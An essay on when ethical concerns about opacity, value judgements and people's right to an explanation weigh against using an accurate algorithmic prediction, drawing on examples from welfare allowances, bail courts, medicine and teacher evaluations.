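# When ethics argues against using an accurate algorithmic prediction

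## Predictions, explanations and the kinds of opacity

An algorithmic prediction is an estimate of an unknown fact or future event about a case, which a computer produces by applying a rule to recorded data. The rule may be a short list of points written by a person or a pattern that a machine-learning program extracted from thousands of past cases. Courts, hospitals, banks, schools and welfare offices all use these predictions to make decisions about people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count by the Pretrial Justice Institute, in which more than 60 percent of the United States population lived in places where courts used a risk assessment tool for pretrial decisions about defendants.

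Much of the criticism of these tools is that they are wrong too often, or wrong more often about some groups than about others. A better tool would answer that criticism. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, what reason could there still be not to use it?

An invented example will keep the question concrete. An office decides 1,000 applications a year for a sickness allowance. The allowance is for people whose illness will last more than a year, which nobody can know on the day of the decision, though time brings out the truth in every case. Caseworkers make their estimate from the file and an interview. A model makes its own from the recorded data alone. The results for one year are these:

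| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers right | 550 | 120 | 670 |
| Caseworkers wrong | 250 | 80 | 330 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The model is right in 800 cases and the caseworkers in 670. Research that compares human judgement with statistical rules often finds a lead in the same direction, though not necessarily of this size. Replacing the caseworkers with the model would remove a net 130 errors a year, because the office would get 250 applicants right whom it now gets wrong, and 120 wrong whom it now gets right. The office would be right 920 times if it followed the caseworkers in those 120 cases and the model in all the others, but usually nobody can tell in advance which cases those are.

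### Prediction and decision

The office's decision is whether to grant the allowance, refuse it, or ask for another medical report. To decide, the office needs a prediction and a judgement about which errors are worse. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 40 percent chance of a long illness. Whether that is enough to grant the allowance depends on how bad it is to refuse someone who stays ill, and to pay someone who recovers in a month. More data about illnesses can't determine how bad those errors are.

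The dependence has an exact form. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, take a clinician who must either keep a patient under observation or treat aggressively, without knowing whether the patient is ill. Call the harm of treating a healthy patient H, the benefit of treating a sick one B, and the probability of illness p. Treatment does better on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as saying that p lies above the cut-off

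t = H / (H + B).

If H and B are equal, the cut-off is one half. In the allowance office, H is the harm of a wrongful payment, and B is the harm the office avoids by paying someone who really is ill for long. Two officials can agree that the applicant has a 40 percent chance of being ill for long and still decide differently. An official who thinks a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment should set the cut-off at 0.2, and will pay the applicant. An official who thinks a wrongful payment is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal should set it at 0.8, and will refuse.

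Dominitz and Manski mention an American Society of Clinical Oncology guideline that recommended doctors consider a preventive drug when a woman's predicted chance of invasive breast cancer within five years is above 0.0166. Under the formula, this cut-off implies that the drug's benefit to a woman who gets the disease is about 59 times its harm to a woman who does not. A patient who dreads the side effects and puts the ratio at 20 ought to use a cut-off of nearly 5 percent, so she can reject the recommendation even if she accepts every prediction.

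Comparing the model's 800 correct decisions with the caseworkers' 670 is incomplete because it counts all errors as equal. Suppose that a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, that the model's 200 errors are 150 refusals and 50 payments, and that the caseworkers' 330 errors are 80 refusals and 250 payments. The weighted total is then 800 for the model and 650 for the caseworkers, so the more accurate predictor does more harm. This is a reason to lower the model's cut-off, which the office can do without bringing the caseworkers back, so unequal errors alone don't defeat the case for the model.

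Dominitz and Manski show that the office could leave prediction to researchers and keep the value judgement for itself, without loss, if the model's probabilities were correct. The researchers would supply the probabilities, and the office would choose a cut-off based on its values, whatever they are. This division of labour is less safe when the probabilities are wrong, because a cut-off that suits correct probabilities may suit incorrect ones badly. Dominitz and Manski think correct models are rare in practice.

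American courts have tried to separate the two tasks. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a tool for judges who decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from an American project for pretrial reform, the tool uses nine factors to estimate the likelihood of three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. Local officials then write a Release Conditions Matrix, a table that links the scores to conditions of release. APPR stresses that the assessment itself recommends neither release nor detention and that the judge makes the final decision. But someone still has to make the value judgement, and local officials largely do so when they write the matrix. Liu and colleagues remark that one such matrix has circulated widely although it is unclear how its thresholds were set.

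A cut-off can also come from a budget. If the office has money for 300 allowances, it may pay the 300 applicants with the highest risk scores. Even then, somebody has chosen to rank people by risk, which favours those in the worst position. Liu and colleagues point out that an office with scarce help might instead favour those who would benefit most from it, and they may be different people.

Accuracy measures how well a model predicts a target that someone has chosen. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, illustrates this with university admissions. A model can rank applicants by the grades they will probably earn, but an admissions officer may also care about need, unusual experience, or what an applicant would add to campus life. The chapter lists several things besides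 accurate prediction that can make a decision good, including attention to all the relevant factors, respect for need or desert, and a policy that people can understand and contest. A process with mediocre accuracy might still be good on those grounds. Opacity affects whether a process meets the last of them.

### Where opacity comes from

A result is opaque to a person who cannot find out or understand why it came about. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same model can be opaque to the applicant and clear to the engineer. Anyone who calls a model a "black box" should therefore specify to whom it is opaque.

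In a 2016 paper, *How the machine "thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, the reader's lack of expertise, and the complexity of the model. Most later writers start from her list. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on medical AI, calls them intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

Secrecy makes a model opaque to everyone its owner denies access. If the allowance office uses a list of twelve questions with points for each answer, and the vendor will not publish the list, the applicant cannot learn why she scored low. The caseworker and the appeal court may not be able to either, although any of them could follow the sum in a minute if they had the list. Müller calls opacity "shallow" when a bank tells a customer only that the system has decided, though the bank itself could find out why. In such cases, a party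 with power over the person affected chooses not to explain the decision, and could remove the opacity completely through disclosure.

When opacity comes from a lack of expertise, disclosure only partly removes it. Suppose the office publishes its model as a page of statistical code. A statistician can now read it, but the applicant, who is the decision subject (the person about whom the office decides), probably can't, and neither can many of the caseworkers. They need help from an expert witness, an advice centre or a plain-language guide. Publishing the code alone explains the model to very few people, but it still matters because it allows experts to begin explaining the model to others.

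Opacity that comes from complexity is the hardest kind to deal with. Suppose the office's model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. Even if the office publishes every weight and hires the engineer who trained the model, nobody can say in human terms why this applicant scored 40 percent. Burrell argued that mathematical optimisation over a great many variables does not fit the way people reason about meaning. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that the number of connections can be too great even for people who are competent to understand the machine, so the problem is not a lack of training. The paper distinguishes this opacity in practice from opacity in principle, where no human is in a position to understand the system, and holds that virtually all machine-learning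 systems trained on large datasets have both kinds. That last claim seems too broad, because a large dataset can also yield a list of twelve questions whose result anyone can follow. The opacity comes from the form of the rule, and the office has some choice over that form.

Disclosing a complex model does not make it understandable. To address this, the office can either use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, or keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a second method produces afterwards.

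*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between two things that can be opaque, the finished prediction rule and the learning process that produced it. An applicant who wants to know why she scored low is asking about the rule. A regulator who wants to know why the rule leans so heavily on, say, length of employment may be asking about the learning. Answering one question probably helps with the other, because the learning produces the rule, but it may not be enough to answer it.

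### What a person asks for in asking why

When a refused applicant asks why, they may want any of at least three kinds of explanation, and much confusion about explainable models comes from failing to distinguish them. A causal explanation describes what produced the result, for example that the short duration of the applicant's earlier illnesses brought the model's score below the cut-off. An intentional explanation describes what someone believed and was trying to achieve, for example that the caseworker thought the illness minor and wanted to keep the money for more serious cases. A normative explanation gives the reasons that justify the result or the rule behind it, for example that earlier recoveries are a fair ground for expecting another one and that the cut-off strikes a defensible balance between the two kinds of error.

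Müller thinks the worry about opacity comes from the normative sense. People expect one another to justify their decisions, and someone who asks why a card company turned her down wants reasons as well as causes. If he is right, even the best technical remedy for complexity may not be enough. The applicant could learn from a perfect causal account that her postcode lowered her score by eight points, but she could still ask what justified the company in counting it. That justification has to come from the people who chose the data, the target and the cut-off, and it may be missing even when the model is simple.

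### Why presentation is a separate problem

A prediction's presentation is the form in which it reaches its user, such as a number, a label, a ranking, a recommendation or a written rationale. Presentation can mislead even when the model is not opaque. For the applicant with the 40 percent chance, the caseworker's screen could show "40 percent", "long illness unlikely", "612th of 1,000" or "refuse", and all four could be faithful to the same calculation. But "refuse" also depends on a cut-off, and with the cut-off at 0.2 the screen would show "grant" instead. A caseworker who reads "refuse" first therefore sees the office's value judgement presented as a finding about the applicant's health.

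The PSA is a real example of a disclosed model whose results still have to be presented in some form. The Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets out the nine factors and the points for each, so anyone can calculate the raw scores. The tool converts the raw scores for missed court dates and new arrests into scales from one to six. It uses the raw score for violence to determine whether to flag the defendant for elevated risk.

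A bare flag for violence does not show a judge how likely violence is, even if the estimate behind it is exactly right for a given defendant. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* reports that, from October 2017 to December 2018, 99 percent of released defendants with such a flag faced no new violent charge while they were free. Sharlyn Grace of the Chicago Community Bond Fund gave the rearrest rates as 1 percent with the flag and half of 1 percent without it. "Twice the risk" and "99 in 100 will do nothing violent" both correctly describe these figures, but they would probably give a judge very different impressions. Grace concluded instead that the tool predicts badly, and she may be right. However, the figures cover only people whom judges released, who may have been less dangerous than the flagged people who stayed in jail.

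The two faults need different fixes. Publishing the points would not correct the flag, and replacing the flag with "1 percent" would not make a neural network easier to understand. An office could commit either fault or both while using a model that is right 800 times in 1,000.

### Three positions

There are three main positions on whether any of this outweighs 130 errors a year. The first is that the office should use the most accurate prediction, whether or not anyone can explain it, because each error avoided is an applicant whom the office would otherwise have misjudged. The second is that the office owes each applicant an explanation she can understand and contest, and that greater accuracy does not remove that obligation. The third is that people should keep making some decisions even though they make more errors, because it matters who judges and whether that person can consider circumstances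 that no rule anticipated.

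## The case for using the most accurate prediction, explained or not

People who hold the first position usually agree that explanations are useful, but they deny that an office is justified in misjudging more people to get one. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) disagrees with them but fairly summarizes their shared view that an opaque model is acceptable even in high-stakes decisions if it is accurate enough, for example as accurate as the person who would otherwise decide. The position would be weak if models rarely predicted better than people, so it relies on a long record of comparisons between the two.

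### People against statistical rules

The psychologist Paul Meehl began the modern comparison of clinicians and statistical rules in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He collected about twenty studies in which both had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training, recovery from psychosis or a return to crime. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better.

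In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that even a crude rule can predict better than people. A linear rule multiplies each fact about a case by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally fit the weights to past cases, but Dawes put the facts on a common scale, decided whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and weighted them all equally. In one of his data sets, people estimated the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts, including test scores and ratings by fellow students. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The equal-weight rule reached 0.60. Dawes concluded that people are good at picking out which facts matter and bad at combining them.

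*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical rules were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and clearly less accurate in 6 to 16 percent, and the rest were close to a tie. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material. This is a problem for the caseworkers in the allowance office, who may well see the interview as their great advantage over the model.

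People sometimes read too much into these older results. They support statistical prediction, but many of the rules were short enough to work out on paper, so a defender of interpretable models can cite Dawes as readily as a defender of opaque ones.

Evidence about machine learning came later, and the most influential study concerns bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) used records of about three-quarters of a million defendants in New York City. Its algorithm added up the outputs of many small decision trees, far too many for a person to follow. It used the charge, criminal record and age to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date, the only risk judges had to consider under New York law.

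Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if the judge had released him. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by relying on the fact that cases reach judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and counted those the algorithm rated riskiest as jailed until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. The remaining defendants missed court at a lower rate than those the stricter judge had released. In a wider simulation, the algorithm could cut what the study calls crime, chiefly missed court dates, by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by about 40 percent without more crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in national data, and they suggest that judges go wrong partly by treating noise as signal.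 But these gains were simulated, and the judges may also have cared about things that the algorithm did not predict.

Newer comparisons have tested even more opaque systems. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 Microsoft paper, reports a test of a program built on a large language model, using 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program had to ask for findings and order tests before naming the disease. It was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for 21 practising physicians. The gap is probably much smaller in an ordinary clinic, because the physicians in the study worked without textbooks, search engines or colleagues, and the journal had published the cases for their difficulty.

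### The argument in steps

Applied to the allowance office, the argument goes as follows:

1. A wrong decision about an allowance harms someone.
2. The opaque model would make 200 wrong decisions a year, and the caseworkers make 330.
3. An office should not choose the procedure that does more harm unless it has a reason worth the extra harm.
4. So the office should use the model, unless it has a reason for keeping the caseworkers that is worth 130 more wrong decisions a year.

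The conclusion depends on how much an explanation is worth. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still think that an explanation is worth 130 errors, but they would have to say why. In an allowance office, such errors cost people money and cause distress. In a hospital they may cause deaths, which is probably why so many of the position's defenders write about medicine.

One objection is that switching to the model would harm the 120 applicants a year whom only the caseworkers judge correctly. A defender can reply that no applicant knows beforehand whether she is one of them. She has a 67 percent chance of a correct decision from the caseworkers and an 80 percent chance from the model, so she has reason to prefer the model. This reply fails for an applicant who knows she belongs to a group that the model judges less accurately than the caseworkers do.

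Buijsman connects the argument with what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, although the argument's defenders do not make that connection themselves. On this view, a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. Criminal trials sometimes convict innocent people, but such a conviction is still justified if the court consistently followed a procedure that usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. Buijsman replies that people decide how to act on a model's predictions, so an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions.

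The figure of 130 also depends on what the office would use instead of the model. So far the alternative has been the caseworkers, but it could be an interpretable model. If that model were right 790 times, refusing the opaque one would mean ten extra errors a year, and being able to check the reasoning might easily justify them. Several studies that Buijsman cites looked for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability and found no clear one. The argument for using an opaque model is therefore strongest where no interpretable model is nearly as accurate. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think this is usually the case with text, images and other data that aren't a neat list of facts.

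### London's argument from medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London traced the demand that good predictions be explained to an old idea of the expert as someone who can explain her judgments. A structural engineer knows what loads a bridge must bear and how its materials behave, so she can tell the public why it will stand, and the public can hold her to account. London agrees that such explanations support trust. But engineers can give them only because they know nearly all the causes at work in a bridge, and doctors are far from knowing the body that well.

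Doctors use many treatments without knowing why they work. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) quotes London's examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and lithium, which they have prescribed as a mood stabiliser for half a century although it is still uncertain why it works. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) adds the example of citrus fruit, which protected sailors from scurvy when nobody knew how.

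London then argues that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, which researchers hoped would protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. In both cases, patients would have done better with care based on test results, even unexplained ones, than with care based on an untested explanation.

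London therefore asks for the kind of evidence about a model that regulators ask for about a drug. Developers should state what the model is for, test it on data from several places, and compare it with standard care in a trial that measures what happens to patients. If patients do better with the model, doctors should use it, but only for that purpose. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models that perform worse a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to this charge.

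In the 2023 chapter, Buijsman objects to comparing a model to aspirin, because aspirin is a treatment and the model is a means of deciding. A doctor who can't say how aspirin works can still say she prescribed it because it helped similar patients in trials. This seems right, but it may not weaken the comparison much, because a doctor who follows a well-tested model can similarly say that it was right in most cases like this one. Buijsman himself allows that people might trust doctors more for their track record than for their reasons.

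Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point to other differences between aspirin and algorithms. Aspirin works the same way every year, but many models change as new data come in. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, while how an algorithm works depends on the people who make it. An office can deal with the first difference by freezing its model and testing every new version. The second is harder to get around, because the office chose its model's data and form and so has to answer for them.

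London limits his argument to fields in which people know little about the underlying causes. The length of an illness is a good example, so the argument applies to the allowance office's prediction. It does not apply to a question like whether the applicant has paid enough contributions to qualify. A written rule settles that, and an official who cannot show how the rule applies has no basis for thinking the answer is right.

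### What "reliable" has to mean

London describes the evidence that would support an opaque model. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that this evidence alone justifies a doctor in believing the model's prediction about her patient. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Most people trust a thermometer on these grounds. Durán and Jongsma call their version computational reliabilism and illustrate it with an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. The medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because a reliable program produced it, even if none of them could retrace the calculation.

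Durán and Jongsma want several kinds of evidence beyond a good score before they call an algorithm reliable. Its developers should compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data. They should also check whether a result holds when the model's assumptions change or is just a by-product of them. There should be a history of earlier systems that succeeded or failed, and experts in the field should have judged the system.

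Buijsman uses the example of a program that scores people for criminality from photographs of their faces to show what expert judgement adds. Even if the program did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts have good reason to think that face shape does not indicate criminality. The high score would probably come from some accident of the data. By this standard, the allowance office can't call its model reliable merely because it was right in 800 of last year's 1,000 cases.

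Experts can reject the face program because they know that it uses faces. But if a model uses thousands of items in a medical record, and nobody knows which ones determine the result, it is much less clear what the experts are supposed to approve. Durán and Jongsma seem to accept some of this, since they would add transparency to their list of evidence. They insist only that transparency cannot establish reliability on its own.

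Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable prediction is enough to decide what to do. If an algorithm warns of sepsis in a premature baby, two doctors can both believe the warning and still act differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

### Other ways to get what explanations are for

Even if reliability is enough to justify a belief, people want explanations for other purposes, such as catching discrimination. Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that interpretability is only a means to such ends and that there are other means. As Buijsman summarises it, an official who needs justification for a belief can get it from the model's reliability, much as Durán and Jongsma say. An official worried about discrimination can look at the pattern of results and correct it with statistical methods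 that don't require anyone to understand the model.

In the allowance office, this check could be quite simple. If the model wrongly refuses 10 percent of men with long illnesses and 20 percent of women with long illnesses, the office can tell from the results alone that something is wrong. The check works because the office eventually learns how long every applicant was ill. It would work less well in a bail court, because nobody learns whether the people in jail would have come to court, and the court may have jailed more members of one group than of another.

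Babic and colleagues agree that opaque models can be acceptable, but they want more than reliability. They propose that a model should be justifiable instead of explainable. Like Müller, they think a justification is what matters most to a refused applicant.

They add that people can justify a decision without knowing how the model works inside. Their example is a patient, Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. The people in charge could justify his place by comparing how urgently patients need a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed, and how long each patient would live afterwards. They could also show that race played no part. But if the first 50 places went to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the next 50, including Tom's, went to Black patients in their twenties in good health, the queue would be hard to justify even if someone could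 explain the calculation perfectly.

Understanding an algorithm doesn't guarantee that people will trust it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple and otherwise fair algorithm for organ donations that lowers a patient's chances of getting an organ if he drives a red sports car. Anyone could understand this algorithm, but understanding it would make them stop trusting it.

They compare justification with an appeal in an American court, where the appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound, not what moved the trial judge. But the comparison exposes a weakness in the proposal. The trial judge wrote an opinion about the case in front of her, whereas an opaque model produces no such opinion, so officials have to compose the reasons afterwards. They can do this for the queue as a whole by studying who ended up where. It is much harder to justify giving Tom place 57 instead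 of place 40 when nobody knows which facts about him made the difference. The officials might offer the same justification even if a clerk had mistyped one of Tom's blood results.

### Accuracy that does not carry over

All of these arguments assume that a model that did well in tests will do well in use. The standard counterexample comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best. When it compared a patient who had died with one who had survived, it gave the first patient the higher risk 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simpler statistical formula.

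One of the other models, a list of readable rules, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. The researchers could remove this rule from the list, but they could not tell what similar patterns the network might contain, so they chose the simpler formula for use with patients.

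An ordinary accuracy test would not expose the danger. In an invented example, 5 in 100 asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 in 100 would die without it, while 10 in 100 other patients die on an ordinary ward. A model trained on these patients' records gives asthma patients a 5 percent risk. A test on more records from the same hospitals confirms the figure, because the asthma patients in those records had intensive care too. If a hospital then used the score to send asthma patients home, 15 more in every 100 would die.

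London replies that the model's prediction was correct, since asthma patients were less likely to die given the treatment they normally received. The error would be to use that prediction to judge who would be in danger without treatment. He thinks the remedy is to specify the model's exact purpose, test it for that purpose, and forbid other uses. Being able to read a model might even make things worse, because people may mistake an association they can see for a cause and act on it.

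This reply is correct about the pneumonia model, but it depends on someone noticing that the two questions differ. The researchers noticed because they had a model they could read. A trial that followed patients might also have revealed the problem, but perhaps only after some had died. The choice between accuracy and readability was also less stark than it looked in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with, and doctors could see and correct how it handled asthma.

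A test result from one place may also not hold in another. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem only if it stops people from ensuring that a model will work in new settings or from working well with it. A defender of accuracy can accept that and ask for a new test in each hospital. But the tests take time and money, and a hospital that skips them lacks evidence that its model errs less than its staff.

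### Accuracy without an agreed right answer

To count errors, someone must first define the right answers. Pierce and colleagues show how inconsistent those definitions can be for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that ranges from fairly harmless to fatal. They cite a review of models for predicting the condition, which found 44 different definitions. Most of the models supposedly followed the same international standard, but most interpretations of it left out the amount of urine a patient passes, although this is the standard's best guide to how the patient will do. Even people who apply the standard correctly can mean different things by a patient's "weight", which may be measured, estimated or ideal for their age and sex.

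Two models could therefore both be right 90 percent of the time while predicting different conditions. A doctor who sees a warning can't tell how seriously to take it unless she knows which definition the model uses. This matters because dialysis can save a life but can also cause dangerous bleeding. The allowance office has a milder version of the problem. It has to decide whether an illness has lasted more than a year if the applicant recovers after eleven months and relapses two weeks later. If the office changed its rule for such cases, the model's 800 correct answers might become 770 or 820.

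The defender can answer that this calls for clear definitions, which anyone can publish without explaining how the model works. Pierce and colleagues largely agree. They insist on clear terms, but hold that accuracy is then usually enough to justify treating today's patient. They think the best reason to look for causal explanations is to improve care for future patients.

Better definitions won't help when the right answer depends on what the person values. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, borrows the case of an opaque system that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Which treatment is best for her depends partly on what she could bear to live with, and no set of medical records contains the correct answer. The system could accurately predict how likely the cancer is to return within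 five years under each treatment, but a defender of accuracy should probably not claim that its ranking is accurate.

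## The case that people are owed an explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C., wanted to improve its schools, where only 8 percent of eighth-graders were at grade level in mathematics. It introduced IMPACT, a statistical model that rated teachers so that the city could find the weakest and consider dismissing them. The model was complex and proprietary to the research firm that built it, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) retells the case from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

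Bax's complaint illustrates the second position, that institutions owe people an explanation. Her complaint would hold even if IMPACT had identified the weakest teachers better than any head teacher could, because the teachers it flagged still would not have known what they had done badly, or whether someone had mixed up their pupils' results.

### What a court decided in Houston

A similar system in Houston led to a court ruling. From 2011 the city's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program licensed from the software company SAS. The program compared how much a teacher's pupils had improved on standardized tests with the average improvement across the state. Dividing the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, gave an index, and teachers with an index below −2 fell into the lowest of five bands. Teachers at −2.01 and −1.99 therefore got different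 ratings, although the difference between their scores was meaningless.

For several years pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). In May 2017 a federal judge decided which of their claims could go to trial (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017).

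The surviving claim concerned procedural due process, the constitutional rule that a government must give people a fair chance to be heard before it takes away their life, liberty or property. A teacher's job counts as property while her contract runs. SAS kept its equations and code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores it received. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher. The district also told teachers that correcting one wrong score would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

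The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not be retested. The appeals court had held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough, because the controllers needed a chance to check their own results. The Texas court thought the same was true of the teachers. It did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, but it held that if keeping them secret made a fair hearing impossible, the district would have to give up the policy of dismissing people on such scores.

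The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, but the court held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". They had also argued that the system was too vague to show them how to improve, but the court thought the general information they had received was definite enough. In October 2017, before any trial, the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the agreement would end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

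This ruling supports the second position less than it seems to. The court counted a score as accurate if it was the one SAS's method would produce from the right data, and it treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question. Letting a teacher's expert rerun the program would have provided the check the court wanted, even if the program had been a neural network that nobody understood. The ruling is therefore an argument against secrecy. Bax wanted to know what justified the measure, and anyone who thinks the city owed her an answer needs a moral argument for that claim.

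### Vredenburgh's test and the interest behind it

Vredenburgh offers the most developed argument of this kind. She takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who regards a right as a limit on what people or institutions may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so she sets three conditions for a right. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. And the burden it imposes must be tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject it.

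She calls this interest informed self-advocacy and introduces it with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, he never learns the rules of the court, and a year later the authorities execute him. He did not know the law, so he could not have avoided punishment by obeying it. He also could not show that the court had made a mistake, because he did not know what it thought he had done.

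Informed self-advocacy consists of three abilities. In the allowance office, representation would mean that people could comment before the office adopted a plan to count short earlier illnesses against applicants. Agency would mean that an applicant could find out what the office looks for and get the right medical report in time. Accountability would mean that after a refusal she could show that her file contained another patient's records. These abilities support one another, because an applicant has little reason to plan around a rule if the office may misapply it and nobody can correct the mistake.

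Vredenburgh limits her argument to institutions that are hierarchical and that people cannot realistically avoid. In a hierarchy, the people who make the rules often don't know the circumstances of those who must follow them. The efficiency of a hierarchy might make up for this if people could leave, but nobody can opt out of the courts, and going without credit or a job is too harmful to be a real choice. She concludes that such institutions are legitimate and fair only if the people under them can learn the rules, follow them and get mistakes corrected.

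Most people would need an explanation, as well as evidence of unfairness, to challenge an unfair decision. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. All the employers used personality tests, and all rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, and his father filed a discrimination complaint. This one piece of evidence was enough for his father, who was a retired lawyer. Most people who learned that they had scored "red" would not know what the score stood for or why an employer should not use it. They would need to know why the employer thought the score was relevant before they could see that the reason was a bad one.

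The same holds before an institution adopts a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, asked the public about repealing its rules on net neutrality. If it had only asked whether internet providers should treat all data equally, few people could have given an answer that reflected their interests. American agencies therefore publish the reasons for a proposed rule along with the rule.

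### What the institution would have to explain

Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people two kinds of explanation, both of which refer to the rules behind a decision. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for having or applying it, while a causal explanation describes what generally brings about the result the rule rewards. A lender might disclose which debt ratio it favours and what tends to help borrowers repay, so that applicants know what to improve. Neither kind has to reconstruct how the computer arrived at a particular score.

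A simple explanation may leave out what matters, and a full one may be too complicated for most people to use. Writing a separate explanation for each person would avoid both problems, but it would be very expensive. She therefore proposes a general description of the rules, combined with free experts who help people apply it to their own cases. She cites Indiana, where the state automated its welfare decisions and applicants received notices that read "failure to cooperate". They no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which document or signature was missing.

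An Australian system for recovering welfare debts shows how useful it can be to know the general rule behind a decision. The system estimated a person's income in each fortnight by spreading her yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would calculate that she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and demand repayment of benefits she had been entitled to. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could see what had gone wrong in their own cases without any record of the individual calculation.

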